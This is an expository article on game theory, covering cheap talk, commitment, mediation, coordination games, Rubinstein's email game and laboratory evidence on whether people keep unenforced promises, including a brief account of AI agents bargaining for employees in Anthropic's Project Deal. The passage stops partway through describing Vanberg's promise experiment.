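# Cooperation and agreement between self-interested agents: cheap talk, commitment and mediation

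## What stands between self-interested parties and an agreement that benefits them all?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what all of them choose. One of its best-known results is that parties who each choose sensibly for themselves can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. Two fishing fleets may empty a sea they both depend on, or a buyer and a seller may walk away from a sale that would have benefited both. A conversation might have helped them, as might a promise, a mediator, an enforceable contract or the prospect of meeting again. Parties can fail to agree for quite different reasons, and which of these remedies would have worked depends on the reason.

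### Players, payoffs and self-interest

A game theorist describes such a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that records how much the player likes the outcome. It need not be money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out in *Multiagent Systems* (2009) that most people would prefer a guaranteed sum of nearly a million dollars to an even chance of two million or nothing, so the value they place on money does not rise in proportion to the amount. A player who is unsure what the others will do weights each possible payoff by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

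"Self-interested" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. A self-interested player acts on its own ranking of outcomes, which may well take into account good things happening to other people. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of Alice, choosing between a club, a film and an evening at home. Her friend Carol's company makes an outing one and a half times as enjoyable, while running into her enemy Bob at the club lowers her enjoyment there from 100 points to 10. Alice's payoffs include these effects before any analysis starts.

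The assumption does rule out counting the same motive twice, because the payoffs already include everything the player cares about, such as guilt, loyalty and spite. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval*, a study of cooperation among language models, that their games are real dilemmas only if the payoffs are complete in this way.

### The temptation to defect

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. In the version below and in the later tables, each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

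| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. It is therefore a dominant action, one that earns more than the alternative whatever the other player does. Both players reason this way and defect, so each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

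A game is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact payoffs, if the lone defector does best, mutual cooperation comes next, then mutual defection, and the lone cooperator does worst. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example from internet traffic. Two users each choose between software that slows down when the network is congested, as the rules require, and faulty software that does not. If both use the correct software, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both use the faulty software, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one uses the faulty software, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds.

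Theorists predict play in games of every kind using an idea from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by departing alone. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may choose at random between actions with probabilities they set themselves. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, added that no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy, one that some other strategy beats whatever the other players do. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in this game the two players can both do better only if they change strategies together.

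Kindness can solve this problem, but it takes more than a little. In the table, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each player values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own, cooperating is dominant when 2*w* exceeds 1, that is, when each cares about the other more than half as much as about itself. Many people in laboratory experiments seem to have motives somewhat like this. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, read the experiments as evidence that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often want to cooperate if the other player does, and not otherwise. Such people are playing a different game from the one the money payoffs describe. The theory of the dilemma applies to whatever conflict remains once the payoffs include the players' concern for each other.

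### The choice among several equilibria

Temptation is not the only way to lose a good outcome. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose their quarry separately. A stag takes two people to bring down, and either of them can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin, who call the hunters Artemis and Calliope, use these payoffs:

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

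If Artemis is certain that Calliope will hunt stag, she wants to hunt stag too, since 9 beats 8. If she is certain that Calliope will hunt rabbits, she wants to hunt rabbits too, since 7 beats 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag. They can still fail to reach it, because hunting stag is risky. Let *p* be the probability that Calliope hunts stag. Artemis expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is above seven eighths. She may think *p* is lower than that even if she trusts Calliope's goodwill, because she may suspect that Calliope has doubts about her.

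In the battle of the sexes, the players also disagree about where to go. Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat would rather go to the opera and Chris to a prize fight.

| | Opera | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Here Pat chooses the row and Chris the column. Again there are two equilibria in which they meet, but now neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, and a quarrel over which to choose may leave both worse off. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises, going to their preferred event with probability 2/3. They fail to meet with probability 5/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by agreeing to the other's preferred event.

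No one in these two games wants to break an agreement once it is in place and both parties expect it to hold. The hunters need enough confidence in each other, and the couple needs a way to settle who gives in. Better enforcement wouldn't directly solve either problem, but talking might. How much it helps depends on when a listener has reason to believe a statement of plans that has no direct effect on payoffs. In the stag hunt, this is less obvious than it seems, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits still gains if her partner goes after the stag.

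### Private information

So far each player has known the other's payoffs. Buyers and sellers seldom do, which is an obstacle to agreement even when both sides would keep any bargain they made. Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which a single object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each trader knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Both can gain from a sale in three of the four equally likely cases, the exception being when the object is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer.

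Suppose a go-between asks both traders for their values and, whenever the buyer's figure is higher, proposes the price halfway between the two. A seller to whom the object is worth nothing can gain by overstating its value when the buyer is honest and equally likely to value it at $20 or $100. If the seller is honest too, the price is $10 or $50, and the expected profit is $30. If the seller claims a value of $80, there is no sale to the $20 buyer, but the $100 buyer pays $90, and the expected profit rises to $45. By the same reasoning, a buyer who values the object at $100 gains just as much by claiming a value of $20 when the seller is honest. But if this seller and this buyer both misreport their values, the go-between receives figures of $80 and $20 and reports that no deal is possible. The traders miss out on a joint gain of $100, even though neither made a mistake in reasoning.

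A better pricing rule can reduce the loss from missed trades, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that it generally cannot eliminate it. When each side's value is private, no voluntary procedure generally secures every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Private information about ability creates the same difficulty. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows how able she is and wants the demanding, better-paid job whether or not she could do it well. Her employer learns nothing when she says she is able, because she would say so either way.

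### Agreements that hold by themselves and agreements that someone enforces

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it when it expects the others to, even with no judge or police to enforce it. The agreement must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the game the parties are playing. "Let us both hunt stag" and "let us both go to the opera" are equilibria of their games. "Let us both cooperate" is not an equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, because a party who expects the other to cooperate gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

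Outside enforcement changes the payoffs. For example, the two players in the prisoner's dilemma could sign a contract that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the victim 2. The lone defector's payoff then falls from 3 to 1 and the lone cooperator's rises from 0 to 2, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1 whatever the other player does. Any penalty above 1 would make cooperation dominant. The contract removes the dilemma without adding any outside money, but only because a third party can see who defected and make that player pay.

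Game theorists have long divided their subject by whether agreements can be enforced. In what Nash called "cooperative" games, players may communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces the terms. Non-cooperative games have no umpire, and the analysis begins, as the committee for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize put it, from the strategies available to each player rather than from a set of possible binding agreements. Nash also proposed connecting the two by writing the negotiation itself into a larger non-cooperative game, with each offer and reply as a move, and then looking for that game's equilibria. Most later work on talk, promises and mediators takes this approach.

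Four additions to a game recur in that work. Cheap talk consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be verified. A commitment is an observable, binding restriction on one's own later choices, as when a player hands over a deposit that it will forfeit if it defects. A mediator is a third party that recommends actions to the players, or acts for those who delegate to it. A contract is an agreement that all parties accept and an outsider enforces, often through payments that depend on actions. Repeating the game can also help, because the prospect of future dealings can make cooperation self-enforcing even in a prisoner's dilemma.

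These additions do not all address the same obstacle. A contract with penalties removes the temptation to defect, but it does little for Myerson's traders, who fail to reach an agreement in the first place. Talk doesn't change the payoffs, so a purely self-interested player who promises to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma has no new reason to keep the promise.

### Agents who act for someone else

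An agent often negotiates on behalf of another person or organisation, called its principal. Lawyers and estate agents do this, and now some software does too. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which the AI company let its Claude models trade personal belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and on what terms. The agents then bargained with one another on an office messaging system without human intervention.

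One employee, Rowan, wanted a bicycle, and another, Celine, had a folding bike that was about ten years old and needed repair. Their agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Celine's asked for about $75, Rowan's offered $55, Celine's suggested splitting the difference, and they settled at $65. The sale illustrates Myerson's problem. When two hagglers meet in the middle, their opening figures fix the price. If Celine's agent had started at $95 and received the same reply, the midpoint would have been $75. Rowan's agent had already advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, which a more guarded buyer would have kept quiet.

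Using an agent also creates a difference between what the principal wants and what the agent pursues. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Two agents can therefore reach an agreement that is a Pareto improvement judged by their instructions but leaves a principal no better off.

Agents like these operate without centralised control when each acts on its own information and towards its own goals. The textbook section *Multiagent Framework* sets out these assumptions for any environment with several agents. They mean that no single owner or designer sees what every agent knows, sets all their goals and orders their actions. A controller who did could easily solve all the games above. It would order both players to cooperate, send both hunters after the stag, toss a coin to choose between the opera and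 the fight, and look up what the object was worth to each trader.

A setting can have courts, trading platforms and mediators and still have no controller, as long as the parties keep their own goals and decide for themselves whether to deal. Project Deal falls somewhere between having a controller and having none. Rowan and Celine had separate agents with separate instructions, but one company employed them both, ran the market, and promised in advance that the goods would actually be exchanged.

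## When can a costless message about one's plans be believed?

A message about one's plans doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs, but it can change the outcome because the listener may act on it. Farrell and Rabin use this point against economists who dismiss all cheap talk. A listener who acts on a false statement makes a mistake, and if the two parties' interests overlap enough, that mistake hurts the speaker too. Even an unscrupulous speaker then has a reason to tell the truth.

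### Two tests for a stated plan

Talk works perfectly in the simplest case. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, and meeting at the station is worth 1. If they miss each other, each gets 0 at a good restaurant or −2 at the station. Before they set off, Susan tells Roberto she is going to the second of the good restaurants.

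If Susan thought Roberto believed her, she would want to go there, because she would expect to find him there. Her message is therefore self-committing, which means that the speaker would want to carry out the stated plan if the listener believed it. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would eat alone if he did. So the message is also self-signalling, which means that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Roberto has good reason to believe her, and each of them gets 3.

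Baliga and Morris (2002) wrote both tests as inequalities in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*. Let *u*(*a*, *c*) be the speaker's payoff when the speaker does *a* and the listener does *c*, and let *r*(*a*) be the listener's best reply to *a*.

- The plan *a* is self-committing if *u*(*a*, *r*(*a*)) > *u*(*a*′, *r*(*a*)) for every other action *a*′ the speaker could take.
- The game is self-signalling for the speaker if, for every *a*, *u*(*a*, *r*(*a*)) > *u*(*a*, *c*) for every action *c* other than *r*(*a*).

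The first condition is that the speaker would keep her word, taking the listener's action as given. In other words, her plan and the listener's best reply to it must form a Nash equilibrium. The second is that, whatever she plans to do, she would not gain by misleading the listener about it while sticking to that plan. This is a strong requirement because it covers every plan she might have.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the message "I will cooperate" is not self-committing, because defecting is dominant and the speaker would defect even if her partner believed her. It is also not self-signalling, because her partner's cooperation gives her 2 extra points whether she plans to cooperate or defect. A real suspect might threaten to harm an accomplice who confesses, but if the accomplice believes the threat, it changes the payoffs and so is more than cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin concede that people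 lie less than this kind of analysis suggests.

### Babbling and shared language

Roberto's trust in Susan depends on her words having their usual meaning, which equilibrium theory does not guarantee. If he ignores whatever she says, she may as well speak at random, and if she speaks at random, he is right to ignore her. Every game with cheap talk has such a "babbling" equilibrium, alongside any equilibria in which talk conveys information. Players can also be in equilibrium while using a private code, in which both know that the name of the second restaurant stands for the third.

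Theorists usually discard implausible equilibria by comparing the payoffs of different moves. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that this method cannot determine what costless messages mean, because none of them directly affects payoffs.

Farrell and Rabin instead assume that the players share a language rich enough for the speaker to express any plan and be sure that the listener understands it. The listener starts from the ordinary meaning and then asks why the speaker would want him to think that. A message can therefore fail because the listener doesn't believe it, but not because he misunderstands it. Rationality alone does not imply this assumption. A listener who refused to presume that words have their usual meaning would make no logical error, though Farrell and Rabin remark that people who think this way tend to end up alone.

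Talking can also lead to a better outcome than following a custom. If everyone in Susan's town knows that friends who forgot to arrange a meeting place go to the station, she and Roberto can find each other there without talking, but dinner will be bad and they will get only 1 each. If they talk briefly in the car park beforehand, they can agree on a better place and get 3 each.

### Aumann's objection

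In the stag hunt, a message can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Hunting stag is riskier, and is worthwhile only if the partner also hunts stag with probability at least 7/8. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes her, both will want to hunt stag, so the message is self-committing.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that the message "I will hunt stag" is not self-signalling. If Artemis sends it but plans to catch rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope does not, so she wants Calliope to believe her whether or not the message is true. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

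Suppose Calliope initially thinks Artemis is equally likely to hunt either animal. The announcement would have to raise the probability that Artemis means it from 1/2 to 7/8, so it must be seven times as likely to come from an Artemis who means it as from one who doesn't. If Artemis would make it either way, the probability stays at 1/2 and Calliope catches rabbits.

Baliga and Morris found a setting in which the objection follows from ordinary equilibrium analysis, with no special assumptions about language. Two firms each decide whether to invest. Each earns 100 from its investment if both invest and nothing if it invests alone. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 otherwise, and only the first firm knows which. If its cost is 110, the first firm will never invest. Without talk, investing would bring the second firm at most 4/5 × 10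 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 on average, so neither firm invests.

Now suppose the first firm announces its cost, and each firm's investment has a small side effect on the other's profit. If the side effect is a loss of 1, a high-cost firm prefers that its partner not invest, so it has no reason to lie. Honest announcements are then an equilibrium, and both firms invest whenever the first firm's cost is low. If the side effect is a gain of 1, a high-cost firm wants its partner to invest even if it won't invest itself, so it would claim a low cost. The second firm therefore can't trust the claim, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium. The gain prevents joint investment even though it makes joint investment more attractive to both firms. The same problem arises in the stag hunt if a hunter who chases rabbits gains a point when her partner goes after the stag.

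Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, reached a related result without private information. Lo's listener may ignore a message or follow its literal meaning, but never does the opposite of what it recommends. Lo then repeatedly deleted weakly dominated strategies, those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. In the battle of the sexes with Pat as the only speaker, this settles everything:

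1. If Pat is going to the fight, Pat wants Chris there too and has nothing to gain by saying "opera". The same holds in reverse, so Pat's words match Pat's plan.
2. Chris can work this out and does best to follow the message.
3. Pat can therefore choose where they meet, says "opera" and goes there.

In an investment game built like the stag hunt, the process stops after the first step. A speaker says "invest" whether or not they will invest, so every combination of actions remains possible, including the good outcome. Lo's result supports the claim that talk cannot guarantee the good outcome in such a game, which is weaker than Aumann's claim.

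### Replies to Aumann

Farrell argued in 1988 that a self-committing message deserves belief. Farrell and Rabin later accepted that Aumann's argument had force but suspected, without offering a proof, that talk would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag. Their closest practical parallel is one firm telling a competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms expect to deal with each other for long enough, keeping such a bargain can be an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It generally isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, which suggests that they have some effect.

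Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, made two criticisms of Aumann's argument. First, it assumes that the players' beliefs are already fixed on one equilibrium, when the hunters' problem is that neither knows what the other will do. Few people in that position would assume that a message has no influence. Second, it limits the hunters to a fixed list of announcements, whereas in a real conversation Artemis could admit that hunting the stag is risky for both of them and explain why she thinks it is worth the risk.

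The order of events may matter too. If Artemis has already settled on rabbits when she speaks, she has a motive to mislead. If she speaks before deciding and expects Calliope to believe her, she will choose stag. Schlag and Vida (2020) modelled listeners who believe a speaker whenever they can make sense of doing so, and found that the timing of talk affects which messages are credible.

Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, dropped the assumption that players' beliefs are in equilibrium. In their level-*k* model, players reason only a few steps, starting from an imagined naive player who picks an action at random and announces it truthfully. A level-1 player assumes the partner is naive, a level-2 player assumes the partner is level 1, and so on. Players also tell the truth when they would gain nothing by lying.

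A level-1 Artemis expects Calliope to choose at random, whatever the message. Hunting stag would then give Artemis 4.5 on average and hunting rabbits 7.5, so she announces rabbits and hunts them. A level-1 Calliope believes the message and hunts stag if Artemis says "stag". A level-2 Artemis foresees this, so she says "stag" and hunts stag. A level-2 Calliope does not expect that message, but she can explain it only as coming from an honest, naive speaker, so she hunts stag too. Two steps of reasoning on each side are therefore enough for both to hunt stag. This explanation depends on limited reasoning and a slight preference for honesty, so it is consistent with Aumann's point, which concerns players who have neither.

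A rabbit hunter gains only one point from a successful lie, so an aversion to lying that outweighed this small gain would make her message self-signalling. In 2008, Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull went further, with players who care about honesty only when their payoffs are otherwise equal. They showed that when such players can talk before a coordination game, only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that a population playing it resists newcomers who behave differently. Heller, in *Language, meaning, and games*, replied that this result comes from the sudden jump in preferences when payoffs are tied, rather than from a small aversion to lying as such.

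In laboratory experiments, talk tends to move players towards the better equilibrium, but Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile when each player had a strict preference about what the other did.

### Two people talking at once

In the battle of the sexes, Pat's announcement "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests, and so does Chris's "I'm going to the fight." The couple meet if only one of them speaks, but if both make these announcements at once, the two credible statements conflict and neither settles where to meet. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

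Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied how much simultaneous talk achieves in such a game. He modeled firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, but the payoffs have the same form. He assumed that neither player has a special claim to lead, so both use the same strategy. If both announce the same event, they go there. If they announce different events, they play as if they had never spoken, which gives each an expected payoff of 2/3.

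Let *q* be the probability that each announces their own favourite. Pat gets 2 by announcing the opera if Chris gives way, and 2/3 if Chris does not. By announcing the fight, Pat gets 1 if Chris also announces it, and 2/3 if Chris has given way at the same moment. Pat is willing to randomise only if the two announcements are equally good:

2(1 − *q*) + (2/3)*q* = *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*)

The solution is *q* = 4/5, and each player's expected payoff is 14/15. The same calculation works for two rounds of talk, with 14/15 replacing 2/3 as the expected payoff if the players fail to agree in the first round.

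| | Chance that they meet | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| One round of talk | 28/45 | 14/15 |
| Two rounds of talk | about 0.66 | 254/255 |
| Very many rounds | approaches 2/3 | approaches 1 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 3/2 |

One round of talk raises each player's expected payoff most of the way from 2/3 to 1, but no number of rounds raises it above 1, which is what either would get by giving way. The longer they can talk, the more each insists on their favourite in the early rounds. If they follow a fair coin toss instead, each expects 3/2, because they always meet and each gets their way half the time.

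Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, proved a general version of this floor. If the players can talk for long enough and end up in equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in their own worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes the floor is 1, because a player can always give up and say, "You choose." In the stag hunt the floor is 9, because the only Pareto-efficient equilibrium is the one where both hunt stag. This contradicts Aumann's result, but it depends on assumptions about how players use language. Without those assumptions, babbling would leave the hunters with 7.

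Farrell's couple could do better with words alone. Farrell and Rabin describe how the two could simulate a coin toss by talking. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they don't. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other cannot change the odds. Farrell and Rabin doubt that couples would do this, since each person is more likely to argue for their favourite. A mediator could toss a coin for them instead.

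It is also unclear why the couple should stop talking when they have failed to agree, since both would prefer either event to taking their chances. Heller and Kuzmics (2020) studied coordination games with private preferences and found that players always coordinate in equilibria they would not want to renegotiate. Farrell's starting figure is also open to question. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, considers a population in which half the people head for their own favourite and the other half expect this and give way. Two people from this population meet half the time without talking, slightly more often than in the equilibrium Farrell used as his baseline. *Let's talk it over*, which reworks Farrell's analysis with level-*k* players, also reaches very different conclusions about how effective talk is.

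### Messages that may not arrive

All these results assume that the listener hears the message and that the speaker knows the listener heard it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a lot can depend on this assumption, even when both players want the same thing.

Ann and Ben each choose between a safe action and a risky one. In normal conditions, both get 10 if both play safe and nothing if both take the risk. One time in four, conditions change and these two payoffs swap. Whatever the conditions, a player who takes the risk alone loses 15 and the other gets nothing. (The numbers are only an illustration.) Ann can see the conditions and Ben cannot. When they change, Ann's computer automatically emails Ben's, Ben's computer confirms receipt, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each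 player sees only how many emails their own computer has sent.

Suppose Ann plays safe in normal conditions. The rest follows step by step:

1. If Ben receives nothing, conditions are almost certainly normal, so he plays safe.
2. If conditions have changed and Ann's first email brings no confirmation, either the email was lost, with probability 1%, or Ben's reply was, with probability 0.99%. The first is slightly more likely, at about 50.25%, and in that case Ben is playing safe. Taking the risk would give Ann at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 15, or about −2.6, so she plays safe too.
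3. If Ben has sent one confirmation and hears no more, it is again slightly more likely that his own email went missing. Ann is then in the position just described and plays safe, so Ben does the same.

The same argument applies however many emails are sent. On average the computers send a hundred before one is lost. By then both players know that conditions have changed, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, but they still play safe. They lack common knowledge, in which the layers never end, and Rubinstein's point is that a large finite number of layers is no substitute for it.

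Rubinstein called his example paradoxical, and it is hard to believe that people would behave this way after fifty confirmations. They would have to follow every step of the argument and be sure that the other player was doing the same. Even a small doubt about the other's reasoning can make the risky action sensible, and players in level-*k* models usually stop reasoning after two or three steps.

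*Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players. But the result depends on the endless confirmations. If Ann's computer sent a single email and Ben's never replied, Ann would think it 99% likely that Ben knew. If she took the risk, Ben's best reply would be to take it whenever he received the email, so her expected payoff would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 15 = 9.75. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that a mediator who informs both players in the same way can also restore coordination, as long as messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake.

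## Do people keep promises that nothing enforces?

If people cared only about their own winnings, one player could settle a battle of the sexes by announcing a move, but a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once would be worthless. Theorists disagree about whether an announcement tells the listener anything in a stag hunt. Economists have tested these claims by having students play the games for money. Most of the experiments hide the players' identities and change the pairs every round, so no one can punish a broken promise or build a reputation for honesty.

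### Announcements in coordination games

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let players announce which action they planned to take. Agranov's survey, *Communication in Games*, reports that pairs coordinated 48% of the time without talk, 95% when only one player could send a message, but only 55% when both sent messages at once. Crawford's 1998 survey puts the rate without talk at 41% and reports that three rounds of simultaneous messages raised it to 63%. Crawford judged these results very close to what Farrell's analysis predicts.

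In the stag hunt, two speakers can do better than one. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a version in which the safe action paid 800 points whatever the partner did, while the risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, without talk, no pairs reached the better equilibrium, compared with 53% with one speaker and 90% with two. Crawford's explanation is that the second message gives reassurance, because a player who has announced the risky action still wants to hear that the partner intends it too.

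These payoffs avoid Aumann's objection, because a player who intends to play safe gets 800 whatever the partner does and gains nothing by misleading the partner. Clark and colleagues therefore compared this game with one in which a safe player earned 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if the partner also played safe. Their 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester each played ten rounds against ten different partners. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer.

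In each game, players announced the risky action more than 80% of the time. When both players announced it, both then took it in 137 of 148 cases (93%) in the first game, but in only 32 of 130 (25%) in the second. Talk also increased mismatches in the second game from 27% to 47% of outcomes, presumably because some players trusted the announcements and others did not.

Charness tested the same objection on 252 students in Barcelona and got nearly the opposite result. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper that read "I intend to play", and the experimenters carried it to the other player. Pairs reached the better equilibrium 86% of the time with these slips and 16% without them. One of his three versions used Artemis and Calliope's payoffs multiplied by ten, so a listener should have hunted stag only if at least 87.5% sure that the speaker would too. Speakers who announced stag in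 that version hunted it 79 times out of 89, or 89%, which was just enough to justify believing them.

| Experiment | Speakers | Does a safe player gain if the partner takes the risk? | Better equilibrium without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
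| Charness | One | Yes | 16% | 86% |

To find out whether the payoffs explained the disagreement, Charness ran more sessions in Barcelona with the Manchester payoffs. Pairs still reached the better equilibrium 84% of the time. The remaining differences are the number of speakers, the use of paper instead of a computer, and the students, who may have had different beliefs about each other. In 2005 Anthony Burton, Graham Loomes and Martin Sefton compared one and two speakers in one study. Ellingsen and Östling report that 52% of pairs in that study reached the better equilibrium with one speaker and 34% with two. The second speaker seems to account for part of the gap, but 52% is far below the Barcelona figure. Talk made a statistically significant difference in both Manchester and Barcelona, so neither experiment supports the strong claim that it conveys nothing.

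Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of events matters. In some sessions, speakers had to record their action before they filled in the message, and listeners knew this. The speakers still announced stag 82% of the time, but pairs reached the better equilibrium only 38% of the time. Results varied widely between groups. In one group of six, players chose stag all 60 times after a stag message, and in another only 3 times out of 46. Aumann's argument best fits these sessions, where the action came before the message.

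An incentive to be honest does not guarantee a good outcome either. Clark and colleagues ran two more sessions with a game in which a player who chose the safe action preferred the partner to choose it too, so no one had a reason to lie. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half the announcements were for the risky action, and play settled on the safe equilibrium, which paid 900 instead of the 1,000 available at the better one. Many players seem to have used their announcements to make sure of the 900.

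### Promises against self-interest

Charness included a prisoner's dilemma to check whether students simply felt bound by what they had written, and found that they did not. Speakers announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of those announcements was true. Listeners didn't believe them and cooperated just as rarely. Duffy and Feltovich (2002) found a similar sensitivity to incentives in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, which compared the effect of messages with that of seeing the partner's previous action. Messages helped more in games where they should in theory be credible, and seeing the previous action helped more in games where messages should not be.

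Talk has a large effect on cooperation in most experiments on social dilemmas, which are games such as the prisoner's dilemma and its versions for larger groups. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of experiments and found that the self-interest model failed most badly on the role of language. He estimated that discussion raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes and found that cooperation was on average 1.01 standard deviations higher in groups that could communicate than in groups that could not. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can talk is more cooperative than about 84% of those who cannot.

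How much talk helps depends on its form. Balliet's average effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Agranov reports that video works about as well as meeting in person, while sound alone does worse. Free written conversation helps less reliably than meeting, and messages that only name an intended action have little or no effect. Charness's slips only named an intended action, so his result is compatible with the meta-analyses. Some of the pooled experiments also repeated the dilemma, which gives players another reason to keep an agreement.

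*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) separates several ways that conversation might raise cooperation, beyond telling players what the others plan. It might make them feel closer, let them make promises, or help them judge how cooperative their partner is. Face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points in the experiment, and He, Offerman and van de Ven attribute about 41 of those points (74%) to players judging their partner and acting accordingly. On this evidence, promises explain only a small part of the gain, and much of it comes from people who are already willing to cooperate recognising one another.

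### Guilt and the value of one's word

Promises have some effect even when nothing enforces them, and economists disagree about why. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied a game in which player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in. If A goes in, player B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10, and gives A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B rolled. A self-interested B would take the $14, so A should stay out.

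Without messages, 44% of the B players chose to roll. When B could first write freely to A, 67% did, and A players went in more often too. Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expect. Let *b* be the probability that B thinks A assigns to a roll. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B believes A expects 10*b* and will be disappointed by that amount if B takes the $14. If B minds each dollar of A's disappointment as much as losing *g* dollars, B rolls when

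14 − 10*gb* < 10, or *gb* > 0.4.

A player with *g* = 0.5 will roll only if *b* exceeds 0.8. A promise can push *b* above that level by giving A more reason to expect a roll. On this account, the promise matters only through the expectations it creates. As the theory predicts, B players who rolled tended to believe more strongly than the others that A expected them to. But the belief may follow from the decision, since people who intend to roll may simply assume that others expect it.

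Christoph Vanberg proposed a different motive in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), a direct preference for keeping one's word. He separated it from guilt by switching partners, in a version of the game without A's decision to go in:

1. Two players exchange messages before they know which of them will decide. Many promise to roll if chosen.
2. A computer picks one of them to be the decider.
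3. In half the cases, the computer then gives the decider a new recipient, who has been exchanging messages with someone else. The decider learns of the switch and can read those messages, but the recipient does not know about it.

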